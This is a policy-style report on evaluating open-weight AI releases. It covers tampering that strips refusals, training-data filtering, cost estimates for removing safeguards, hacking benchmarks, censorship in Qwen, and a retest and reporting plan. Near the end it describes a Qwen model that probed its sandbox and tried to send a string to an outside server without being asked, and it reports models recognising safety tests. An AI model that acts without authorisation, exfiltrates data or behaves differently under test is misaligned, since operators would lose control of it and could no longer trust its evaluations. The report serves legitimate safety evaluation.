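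An attacker may not even need to tamper with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but US government testers also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyberattacks.

The comparison models are also out of date. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. An evaluator who compared a new model with DeepSeek R1-0528 would now record a large advance even if the new model only matched models that anyone can already download.

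### Twenty-one models under attack

OpenAI's study examined one model in depth, while *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared how well refusals survive tampering in 21 models. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8B parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

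Researchers applied nine tampering methods, two of which used only harmless data, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. An automatic grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers kept the highest score for each combination, counting only tampered copies that had lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

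Without that condition, one search produced a copy of Qwen3-8B that scored high for harmfulness but whose general-knowledge score had dropped from 59% to 18%, too low for it to be much use to an attacker.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended 7B and 8B models all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Some smaller Qwen3 models resisted tampering slightly better. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious methods, compared with 0.84 for its base model, partly because it refused more often and partly because its harmful answers were lower in quality. By contrast, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models gave higher-quality harmful answers after tampering than their base models did.

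The TAR defence lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, the best result among the defended models. But it also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 45% to 18%, even before any tampering. Another defence, CRL, preserved that score and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning (0.26 against 0.35), but made almost no difference to malicious tampering.

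Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8B models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. One, Booster, did well against a deliberately weakened attack, lowering Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but against the full-strength version every score was at least 0.82.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported encouraging results against dozens of attacks, though TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

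The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* warns that people could use tampered models for disinformation, scams or instructions for making hazardous chemicals. The study supports the claim that tampering removes refusals, but it did not test whether the chemical instructions would work. Most of the models were not "leading" ones, despite the title. Smaller trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.88 and 0.93, so being larger did not protect these models.

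Evaluators can therefore focus on measuring what a model knows and can do, and assume that a determined attacker will get past its refusals.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might instead prevent the model from learning the dangerous subject at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep some harmless documents that the term list had flagged.

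Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material in 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

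Filtering training data fails when an attacker supplies the missing information. Models trained on filtered data answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer. A further safeguard blocked this, but it stopped working after additional training, and no combination of defences withstood both the supplied passage and the additional training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

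*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering training data with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In models with 1.8B parameters, attackers needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo unlearning, and 13 times as many to undo the filtering of individual tokens.

Results are less encouraging for protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text and which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left out viral proteins when training models with 8M to 3B parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, particularly at the larger sizes, but further training on the missing sequences restored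 almost all of the lost performance. This training took more computation in larger models but cost under $80 even at 3B parameters. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by repeatedly pushing a model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1B parameters, training the model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn from, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

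The knowledge that a filter removes often has good uses. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, scaling an unfiltered model from 8M to 3B parameters improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. A filtered model gained only 36% as much, though its gains on other proteins were almost the same as the unfiltered model's. Vaccine designers would want the ability that the filter weakened. Good and harmful uses are even harder to separate in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack.

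A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is, by itself, weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved in this way, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. An evaluator therefore has to measure what a filtered model knows, then measure it again after further training and with relevant documents supplied. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

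### What tampering costs

Published estimates run from tens of dollars to millions, mainly because they refer to different kinds of tampering.

| Aim | Model | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo safety training | Llama 2, 70B | Under $200 | Study cited by Toh and Jain |
| Remove safeguards | GLM-5.3 | About $1,200 | Vonk |
| Teach filtered-out biology | *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B | About $50 | Maiwald and colleagues |
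| Teach filtered-out viral proteins | Protein model, 3B | $47 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Add as much dangerous capability as possible | gpt-oss-120b | $1 million or more | Budget assumed by Wallace and colleagues |

The $50 figure is the price of about ten hours on one powerful chip. It covers a training run like those of O'Brien and colleagues. They described their models as still resistant at 10,000 steps, so a full recovery might cost more. The estimates for filtered models also leave out skilled labour, failed attempts and the work of finding suitable data. An attacker who had to try 40 settings at $50 each would spend $2,000, which would not stop a criminal group but might stop someone acting on impulse.

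If Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 applied to the 6.9B model, the cost of one run would rise from $50 to about $1,000. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different subjects and model sizes, but it suggests that money will not be the main obstacle for models this small, though expertise and data may be.

The million-dollar figure is an assumed budget, not a record of actual spending. Further training on that budget barely improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance because the model lacked the general ability to benefit from it. Developers should therefore report one estimate for an attacker who only removes the safeguards and another for an attacker who can afford extensive further training.

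### Where the ceiling can fail

Evaluators may struggle to match the effort an attacker would make. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outside evaluators have. A university group testing Qwen on a small budget could easily underestimate what a government could do with it. Attackers also outnumber evaluators. Suppose 200 groups tamper with a model and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a clearly better method than the evaluator's. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and that group can then share its modified model with everyone else.

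The best check is whether extra effort still raises the score. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity results, and none added more than four percentage points. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a model's limit than a single low score, although an attacker might still find a method nobody has tried.

A model's ceiling can also rise after the test, even though its weights stay the same, as agent software improves, new training data appear and stronger models become available as teachers. Wallace and colleagues say that more sophisticated agent software, or further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out, might improve on their results. Their ceiling for gpt-oss therefore reflects the methods of August 2025.

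An evaluator can't use a model's capability ceiling to predict harms other than misuse, such as a model uploading a file that nobody asked it to send or a medical fine-tune giving a patient bad advice. A derivative can cause that kind of harm because it is less capable than its parent. The ceiling is also uninformative for some misuse that takes little skill. Almost any current model can write a convincing scam email, so for fraud an evaluator learns more from the model's refusals and from how many people use it.

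### Added risk

A developer might accept all this but argue that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people already have, not by its ceiling, because an attacker who can't get one model will use another. By this reasoning, it hardly matters if a later tool makes gpt-oss more dangerous, provided the same tool works at least as well on stronger models that are already public.

The argument is sound and explains much of OpenAI's decision, but the answer depends on what the evaluator counts as already available. A closed model is a poor baseline if its owner can monitor and block users. Open models are better, and the evaluator should remove their safeguards too. The baseline also has to be recent. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, but later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at building exploits.

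A rule that allows each release to score up to 5 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability would pass ten successive releases that each add 3 points, even though together they would raise the level by 30. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase from each release. A developer can also benefit from waiting, because the first company to publish a model with a new dangerous capability adds a great deal of risk, while a rival that publishes an equally capable model a month later adds very little.

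Zhipu initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then published the weights. Closed models with similar hacking abilities already existed, but their developers controlled who could use them. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders who rely on early access to closed models therefore have less time to fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable open model.

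Evidence of actual harm is thin so far. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert, co-author of the ATOM report, thinks the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model weakens the case for banning open models. But Lambert was writing on 6 October, little more than a month after the weights came out, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. In August 2026, researchers found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

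For a family like Qwen, added risk also depends on the attacker's hardware. If the largest open Qwen model is weaker at cyberattacks than GLM-5.3, it adds little for a group that can run either. But someone with a single workstation can't run a model that large. For a 27B or 35B Qwen model, the relevant comparison is the most capable model that already runs on the same machine. A small Qwen model could therefore add more risk for that attacker than the largest one adds for a well-equipped group.

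## Deciding whether old results hold for a new release

Alibaba announced models under five Qwen version numbers between February and December 2026. At that pace, an evaluation that takes three months can describe an outdated model by the time it is published. Few evaluators have the resources to repeat every test for every release, but reusing old results means assuming that nothing relevant has changed. Evaluators have to work out which old results a change puts in doubt, and the smallest test that would show whether they still hold.

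### What changes between releases

| Change | Results it puts in doubt | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining data | Dangerous knowledge, and scores on public tests that the new data may contain | Capability tests, including some unpublished questions |
| New post-training | Refusals, political censorship, and skills that reinforcement learning can build, such as writing exploits | A paired refusal test and a short capability test |
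| New architecture | Fits of safety results against model size, tampering costs, and anything read from internal activity | Refusals at several sizes |
| New reasoning mode | Refusal rates, and harmful text in the reasoning | The same prompts at each reasoning setting |
| New tools | Misuse of agents, unprompted actions, and hijacking by text the model reads | Agent tests in a sealed environment |

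A release usually combines several of these changes, and outsiders can see only some of them. The configuration file shows a new architecture, and the model card normally describes new reasoning settings. Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so an evaluator has to infer changes in training from test results.

Some results stop holding after almost any change to a model. Kaya found that the effect of 4-bit quantisation on refusals comes from the specific pattern of rounding errors in each copy. Further training changes the weights and therefore the pattern, so a result for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B is a poor guide to a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B. Other results hold for longer. Tampering defeated the refusals of all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, so an evaluator can assume it will also defeat those of the next release unless someone shows otherwise.

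Two models with nearly the same name can also differ in their tools. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an experimental preview of the architecture for Qwen4. The official version, Qwen3.8-Flash, adds built-in tools and accepts a million tokens of text by default, so an agent test of Flash-Next does not cover Flash. The stated size of Flash-Next (125B), like that of Qwen4-35B-A3B, leaves out a lookup table. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts Flash-Next's total at 176B with the table included.

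### Refusals in successive releases

There is little direct evidence on refusals. One useful source is *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of harmful requests in English and seven African languages. For each language, it includes 100 requests translated from an existing English test, 100 adapted to African settings, and 343 based on originals by writers in Nigeria. A language model sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and deflections. Deflections are off-target replies, which usually mean the tested model did not understand the request.

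The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three sets of requests. The last column covers six of the African languages.

| Models, oldest first | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 39.9, 16.5, 5.8 | 38.1, 23.5, 9.3 |
| Grok-3, Grok-4, Grok-4.3 | 32.8, 23.1, 17.9 | 31.5, 9.0, 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 26.1, 15.4 | 15.6, 16.6 |

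Gemma is the only open-weight family with two successive releases in the test, and the two models are close in size. The newer one's rate was 11 points lower in English, too large a drop to be chance. It did not improve in the African languages, where refusals fell from 75.5% to 68.8% and deflections rose from 8.9% to 14.6%. An evaluator who tested Gemma 4 only in English would have reported a clear safety gain that may not extend to speakers of Hausa or Yorùbá.

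Akinode and colleagues conclude that newer generations consistently reduce failure rates, but their evidence comes from the closed GPT and Grok models, and there are exceptions even among these. On the newly written requests in Amharic, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.1% for Grok-3 to 18.4% for Grok-4.3, while deflections fell from about 50% to 27%. The newer model probably understood more of the requests and complied with some of them. A release that improves a model's understanding of a language can therefore undo an apparently good safety result in that language.

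The African-language figures are less reliable than the English ones. The automatic grader agreed with native speakers on 80% of Swahili replies but only 57% of Amharic ones, and this check did not include Gemma. The 1-point rise is too small to show that Gemma 4 became less safe. There is stronger evidence that the large English improvement did not carry over to the African languages.

Llama's record is also mixed. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B complied with less than half as many harmful biology requests as Llama-3.1-70B, but later Llama models lost the unusual resistance to automated jailbreaks that Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 8B model had.

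### Kimi's hacking score

Dangerous capability can rise much faster than refusals improve. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 14 weeks later. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The score rose this much even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the released model's training. A version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, so the rest of the new training added 57 points and the removal reduced that gain by about 10 points, or a sixth. The removal probably had so little effect because writing exploits draws on general skill in programming and debugging. The released model still scored 48 points higher than K3, so someone who knew only about the cuts could have been wrong to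 treat K3's score as an upper limit for its successor.

An evaluator could not have predicted the change from the version number either. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the sizes of the two models that they share a base and differ mainly in post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If he is right, an evaluator who retested only after changes to the architecture or pretraining data would have skipped this release.

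### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested several DeepSeek and Kimi models, but only some of their results form a series. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking has the most useful comparison, with scores for Kimi and three DeepSeek models on the same tests. CVE-Bench and Cybench measure skill at hacking, SWE-Bench Verified measures skill at fixing faults in real software, and MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge.

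| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

The R1-0528 update kept the R1 name, but its Cybench score was more than double the original's, while its general-knowledge score rose by only 1.5 points. A quick knowledge test therefore can't show whether the hacking tests need repeating. CAISI describes Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied, better than the CVE-Bench results, where Kimi scored 14 points higher.

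The Cybench hacking scores stop at DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 40%. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a different set of 285 difficult hacking challenges and estimated a score of 32% from a subset of the runs. The newer test is harder, so the lower score does not show a decline in hacking ability. Both reports include SWE-Bench Verified, on which the score rose from 54.8% to 74%.

CAISI has a way to put models that took different tests on one scale. It comes from exam scoring and is called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

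*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

If enough models have attempted overlapping sets of tasks, the fit can estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the Claude model's odds of solving any given task are about three times as high. The fit gives each model a single ability across all tasks, so a combined score for hacking, mathematics and science can stay the same while hacking improves and mathematics gets worse.

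The choice of tests also affects how large an advance appears. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. That check is worth repeating whenever a new release does unexpectedly badly.

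For more recent models, the best series of results comes from attacks on AISI's simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older closed model that was not among the best at hacking. According to AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

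The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the best American models an average of 76.2%. K3 never gained full control of the target. Refusals had little effect on the results because K3 attempted the attacks it was asked to carry out, and AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

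| Models compared | Shared hacking test | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CVE-Bench, Cybench | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | None | Only on other subjects |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and K3 | None | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | AISI's simulated network | Yes |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's in-house test | Yes, on that test only |

Moonshot's test and ExploitBench contain different tasks. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test and 32.2% on ExploitBench, but that similarity doesn't justify converting K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test into an ExploitBench score.

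Evaluators can keep scores comparable over time by keeping part of the old test whenever they change it. AISI uses a fixed set of 70 of its 96 shorter hacking tasks for this purpose. When CAISI expanded its questions on Chinese censorship, it instead warned that the new scores were not comparable with those in its earlier DeepSeek report, and gave new scores for R1 and R1-0528 beside Kimi's.

There is no such link for DeepSeek in tests of agent hijacking, in which text planted in a document or web page takes control of an agent. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American models. In 2026, publicly available attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers probably more robust than other open-weight models. GLM comes from a different developer, so this result does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the problem.

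### Political censorship in Qwen

If several groups find the same behaviour in different releases, an evaluator can reasonably expect it in the next one. Political censorship in Qwen meets that standard. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes three sets of measurements.

| Date | Tester | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
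| May 2025 | SpeechMap | Qwen3 open models | Broad censorship on topics critical of China |
| October 2026 | Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Censorship, bias or propaganda in 46.6% of answers to 500 questions |
| October 2026 | Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Censorship in 98 of 113 answers (86.7%) |

SpeechMap, a public research project, found the most thorough censorship when it asked questions in Chinese, some in English, and only occasional censorship in Finnish. Hirundo and Interpretic AI both publish altered Qwen models with less censorship, so each benefits if its own version looks better than the original. Interpretic AI's altered model censored 4 of the 113 answers, and Hirundo's reduced the censorship rate on Hirundo's own questions to 4.0%.

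Interpretic AI used questions that two researchers had published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, but asked them only in Chinese. A language model judged the answers, and Interpretic AI's model page does not identify the judge or mention any human check. Hirundo wrote its own 500 questions. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's figures.

Other evidence supports this. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that when the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, they gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41% of cases. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 also give developers a lasting reason to train models this way, because they forbid generative AI services from producing several kinds of political content. The rules cover services to the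 public in mainland China, and anoni.net found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But a developer that trains one model for both a public service and open release may well leave the censorship in.

The repeated findings do not show whether censorship is increasing, because Hirundo's 46.6% and Interpretic AI's 86.7% come from different models, questions and graders. To measure a trend, someone would have to test similarly sized Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models on the *PNAS Nexus* questions, using the same grader.

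News coverage can make the evidence seem broader than it is. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* calls Qwen "an AI model downloaded over 3 billion times". That figure is Alibaba's total for all its models, most of which nobody has tested for censorship.

### One client-dependent coding gap and one attempted upload

Hirundo's other finding has much less support. The company had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client. It then ran standard attacks on the programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a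 neutral client.

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that these gaps are not due to chance. But Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The result is therefore a poor guide to other coding tasks, let alone other Qwen releases. Hirundo also says it can't tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

Cohere's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is based on a single event, which occurred during a benchmark task that asked for a rule to detect malware downloads. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* says that the model had just stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model then listed a temporary folder, looked for file-transfer programs, read the network settings and tried to send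 a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The test environment had no outside connection, so no data left it.

Cohere put the frequency at less than one call in 100,000, and running the same prompt again produced an ordinary detection rule. Cohere could not say whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought the latter more likely. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had not answered questions from two news organisations by the following day.

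*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Nick Frosst, co-founder of Alibaba's competitor Cohere, as saying that "Qwen models" may try to contact servers in China without prompting. His claim goes further than the evidence, because Cohere's observation concerns one experimental model with an architecture that earlier Qwen releases did not have.

By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 calls without an incident to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a later release's incident rate is below one in 100,000. A more efficient way to check whether the new release behaves the same way is to replay Cohere's task hundreds of times on both it and Flash-Next, starting just before the model's first command.

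Even at a low rate, a company whose agents make 10 million calls could see up to 100 attempts. Such a company should block outgoing connections that its agents don't need, which takes little effort and works whether or not the new release behaves the same way.

### A rule for accepting a new release

Refusal rates almost always differ slightly between releases, so an evaluator needs to decide in advance how large an increase in failures is acceptable. One reasonable rule is to accept the new release on a given test only if the evidence shows that its failure rate is at most 3 percentage points higher than the old release's. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to check that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one.

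The evaluator runs both releases on the same prompts, as in any paired comparison. Let *n* be the number of prompts, *b* the number that only the new release fails and *c* the number that only the old one fails. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The first part is the measured increase, and the second allows for chance. Here is the rule applied to two tests with the same failure rates:

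| | 1,000 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old release fails | 100 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| New release fails | 105 (10.5%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Only the old release fails (*c*) | 35 | 7 |
| Only the new release fails (*b*) | 40 | 8 |
| Measured increase | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Upper bound | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Accept? | Yes | Not yet |

An ordinary significance test would find no difference in either case, so an evaluator using one might reuse the old result. Very small tests rarely find a significant difference, so this approach rewards careless testing. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small test makes acceptance harder. The 200-prompt result means that the evaluator needs more prompts, not that the new release is worse. If the new release is half a point worse and the two models disagree on 7.5% of prompts, about 740 prompts give an 80% chance of acceptance.

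The 3-point limit is a judgement, stricter than the 5 points suggested for a derivative because a popular release becomes the starting point for thousands of derivatives. It is still too loose when failures are rare, since a rise from 1% to 4% is only 3 points but means four times as many failures. For the most serious harms, a person should read the new release's reply to every prompt that it fails and the old release passed.

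Small increases in failures can add up over several releases, just as small increases in dangerous capability can. The evaluator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older one, such as the last one that was fully evaluated.

Suppose a release has to pass all five of such a set of tests, perhaps in different languages. This requirement needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a release that is more than 3 points worse on any one test still has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test. However, it does produce more false alarms. If a sound release has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising the chance on each test to 95% raises the chance of passing all five to 77%, but takes more prompts.

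Applying the rule requires results for individual prompts. TukaBench's averages are not enough because they do not show how many requests one of the two Gemma models failed and the other passed.

### A retest plan

The law may set its own conditions for relying on an earlier model's evaluation. To decide whether the old results still hold on technical grounds, evaluators can use a three-level plan that reserves most of the work for the releases that need it.

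| Level | When | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Every release | Paired refusals, a short capability test and known problems |
| Partial retest | A quick check is inconclusive, or one feature has changed | The tests that the change puts in doubt |
| Full evaluation | Any trigger below | Everything, including tests without safeguards |

The quick check should cover the release's most used and most capable models. The evaluator should compare each one with a predecessor of similar size, to avoid mistaking an effect of size for a change between releases. This is fairly easy for Qwen, because Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 each include a 27B model. The refusal test needs about 1,000 harmful requests in each of the main languages the model's users speak, along with some harmless ones. The evaluator should repeat the test at the reasoning settings people use most.

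About 40 hacking tasks would be enough for a first look at capability. The margin of error would be around 15 points, so the test would almost certainly detect a rise as large as Kimi's but would not reliably detect a 5-point rise. The last part of the quick check replays situations in which earlier models in the family behaved badly, such as political questions in Chinese, hijacking attempts and the malware task from Cohere's report.

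Any of these should trigger a full evaluation:

- The upper bound on a refusal test is still above 3 points after the evaluator has doubled the number of prompts.
- The capability score is clearly higher than that of any member that has had a full evaluation.
- The release has a new architecture or a newly pretrained base, or is much larger than any earlier open member.
- The model has gained built-in tools or a new kind of input.
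- The developer reports adding or removing training data on a dangerous subject.
- A person confirms that the model gave usable help with a weapon capable of mass casualties.
- Three releases in a row have relied on the same full evaluation.

Suppose an evaluator had fully evaluated Qwen3.5 in early 2026. Alibaba then published six more open general-purpose models by 4 December. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would have needed a full evaluation because it has six times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen4-35B-A3B would have needed one because of their new architecture. The two Qwen3.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B could have kept the older results if they passed the quick check.

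## Reporting the result and deciding who must test again

A company that runs a Qwen model can rely on someone else's evaluation only if it can tell that the evaluation covers its own copy. The model's name isn't enough, because different model files can have the same name.

### What a usable report contains

An evaluation report should identify the exact weights tested, preferably with both a file hash and a commit identifier. A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so people can check whether their file is the one the evaluator tested, wherever they got it. A commit identifier identifies a specific version of the whole repository, including the chat template and configuration files.

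Readers also need the settings, the dates, and the results with their margins of error. The report should include two things that are easy to forget, a list of the models the evaluator left out and every claim about an untested model, with the grounds for it. It should also list the events that would make it no longer valid.

Here is a short version for Heron 2, an invented family with instruction-tuned models at 2B, 8B, 30B and 120B, plus a 30B coding model.

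| Entry | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Weights | 120B: commit 4f1c09e, hash beginning 9a3e71. Others in an annex |
| Dates and funding | 9 to 20 November 2026, paid for by a bank that uses the 8B model |
| Settings | Developer's chat template, no system prompt, temperature 1.0, reasoning on, five replies per prompt, 16-bit weights on the evaluator's own machines |
| Full tests | 8B and 120B |
| Refusal test only | 2B and 30B |
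| Left out | Coding model, base models, image input, all languages except English and Chinese |
| Harmful requests accepted | 2B: 9%, 8B: 7%, 30B: 4%, 120B: 6% (each within 3 points) |
| Hacking tasks solved without safeguards | 8B: 6%, 120B: 30% (22 to 40%) |
| Claim about 30B | No better at hacking than 120B. Grounds: same release and, according to the developer, the same training data |
| Claim about the developer's 8-bit copies | Refusals within 3 points of the originals. Grounds: a paired test of the 8B copy, and similar results in other families |
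| No claim | Coding model, fine-tunes, merges, 4-bit copies |
| Ends when | The files change, the model gains built-in tools, a new method clearly raises the hacking score, or a year passes |

A hospital that wants to use a 4-bit medical fine-tune of the 30B model needs to run its own refusal test, because the report doesn't cover such copies. It can probably still use the hacking result, since medical training is unlikely to make a 30B model better at hacking than the 120B one. But that claim relies on what the developer has said about its training data. If the 30B model had extra security training, the claim would no longer hold, though the measured results would still be valid.

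It is harder to report whether the models recognised the test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that, according to Clement Neo of Neo Research, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on a measure of the ability to recognise tests, the highest of any model tested. An evaluator can at least state how often a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and whether the model refused more often in those replies.

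The public version should leave out material such as working jailbreaks and usable answers about weapons. The evaluator can give this material to a public institute and keep the full records. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to keep their own records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That is a sensible period for open weights because old copies stay in use.

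### What developers publish

Few Chinese releases come with anything like this. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Published by the developer | Models | Share |
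|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

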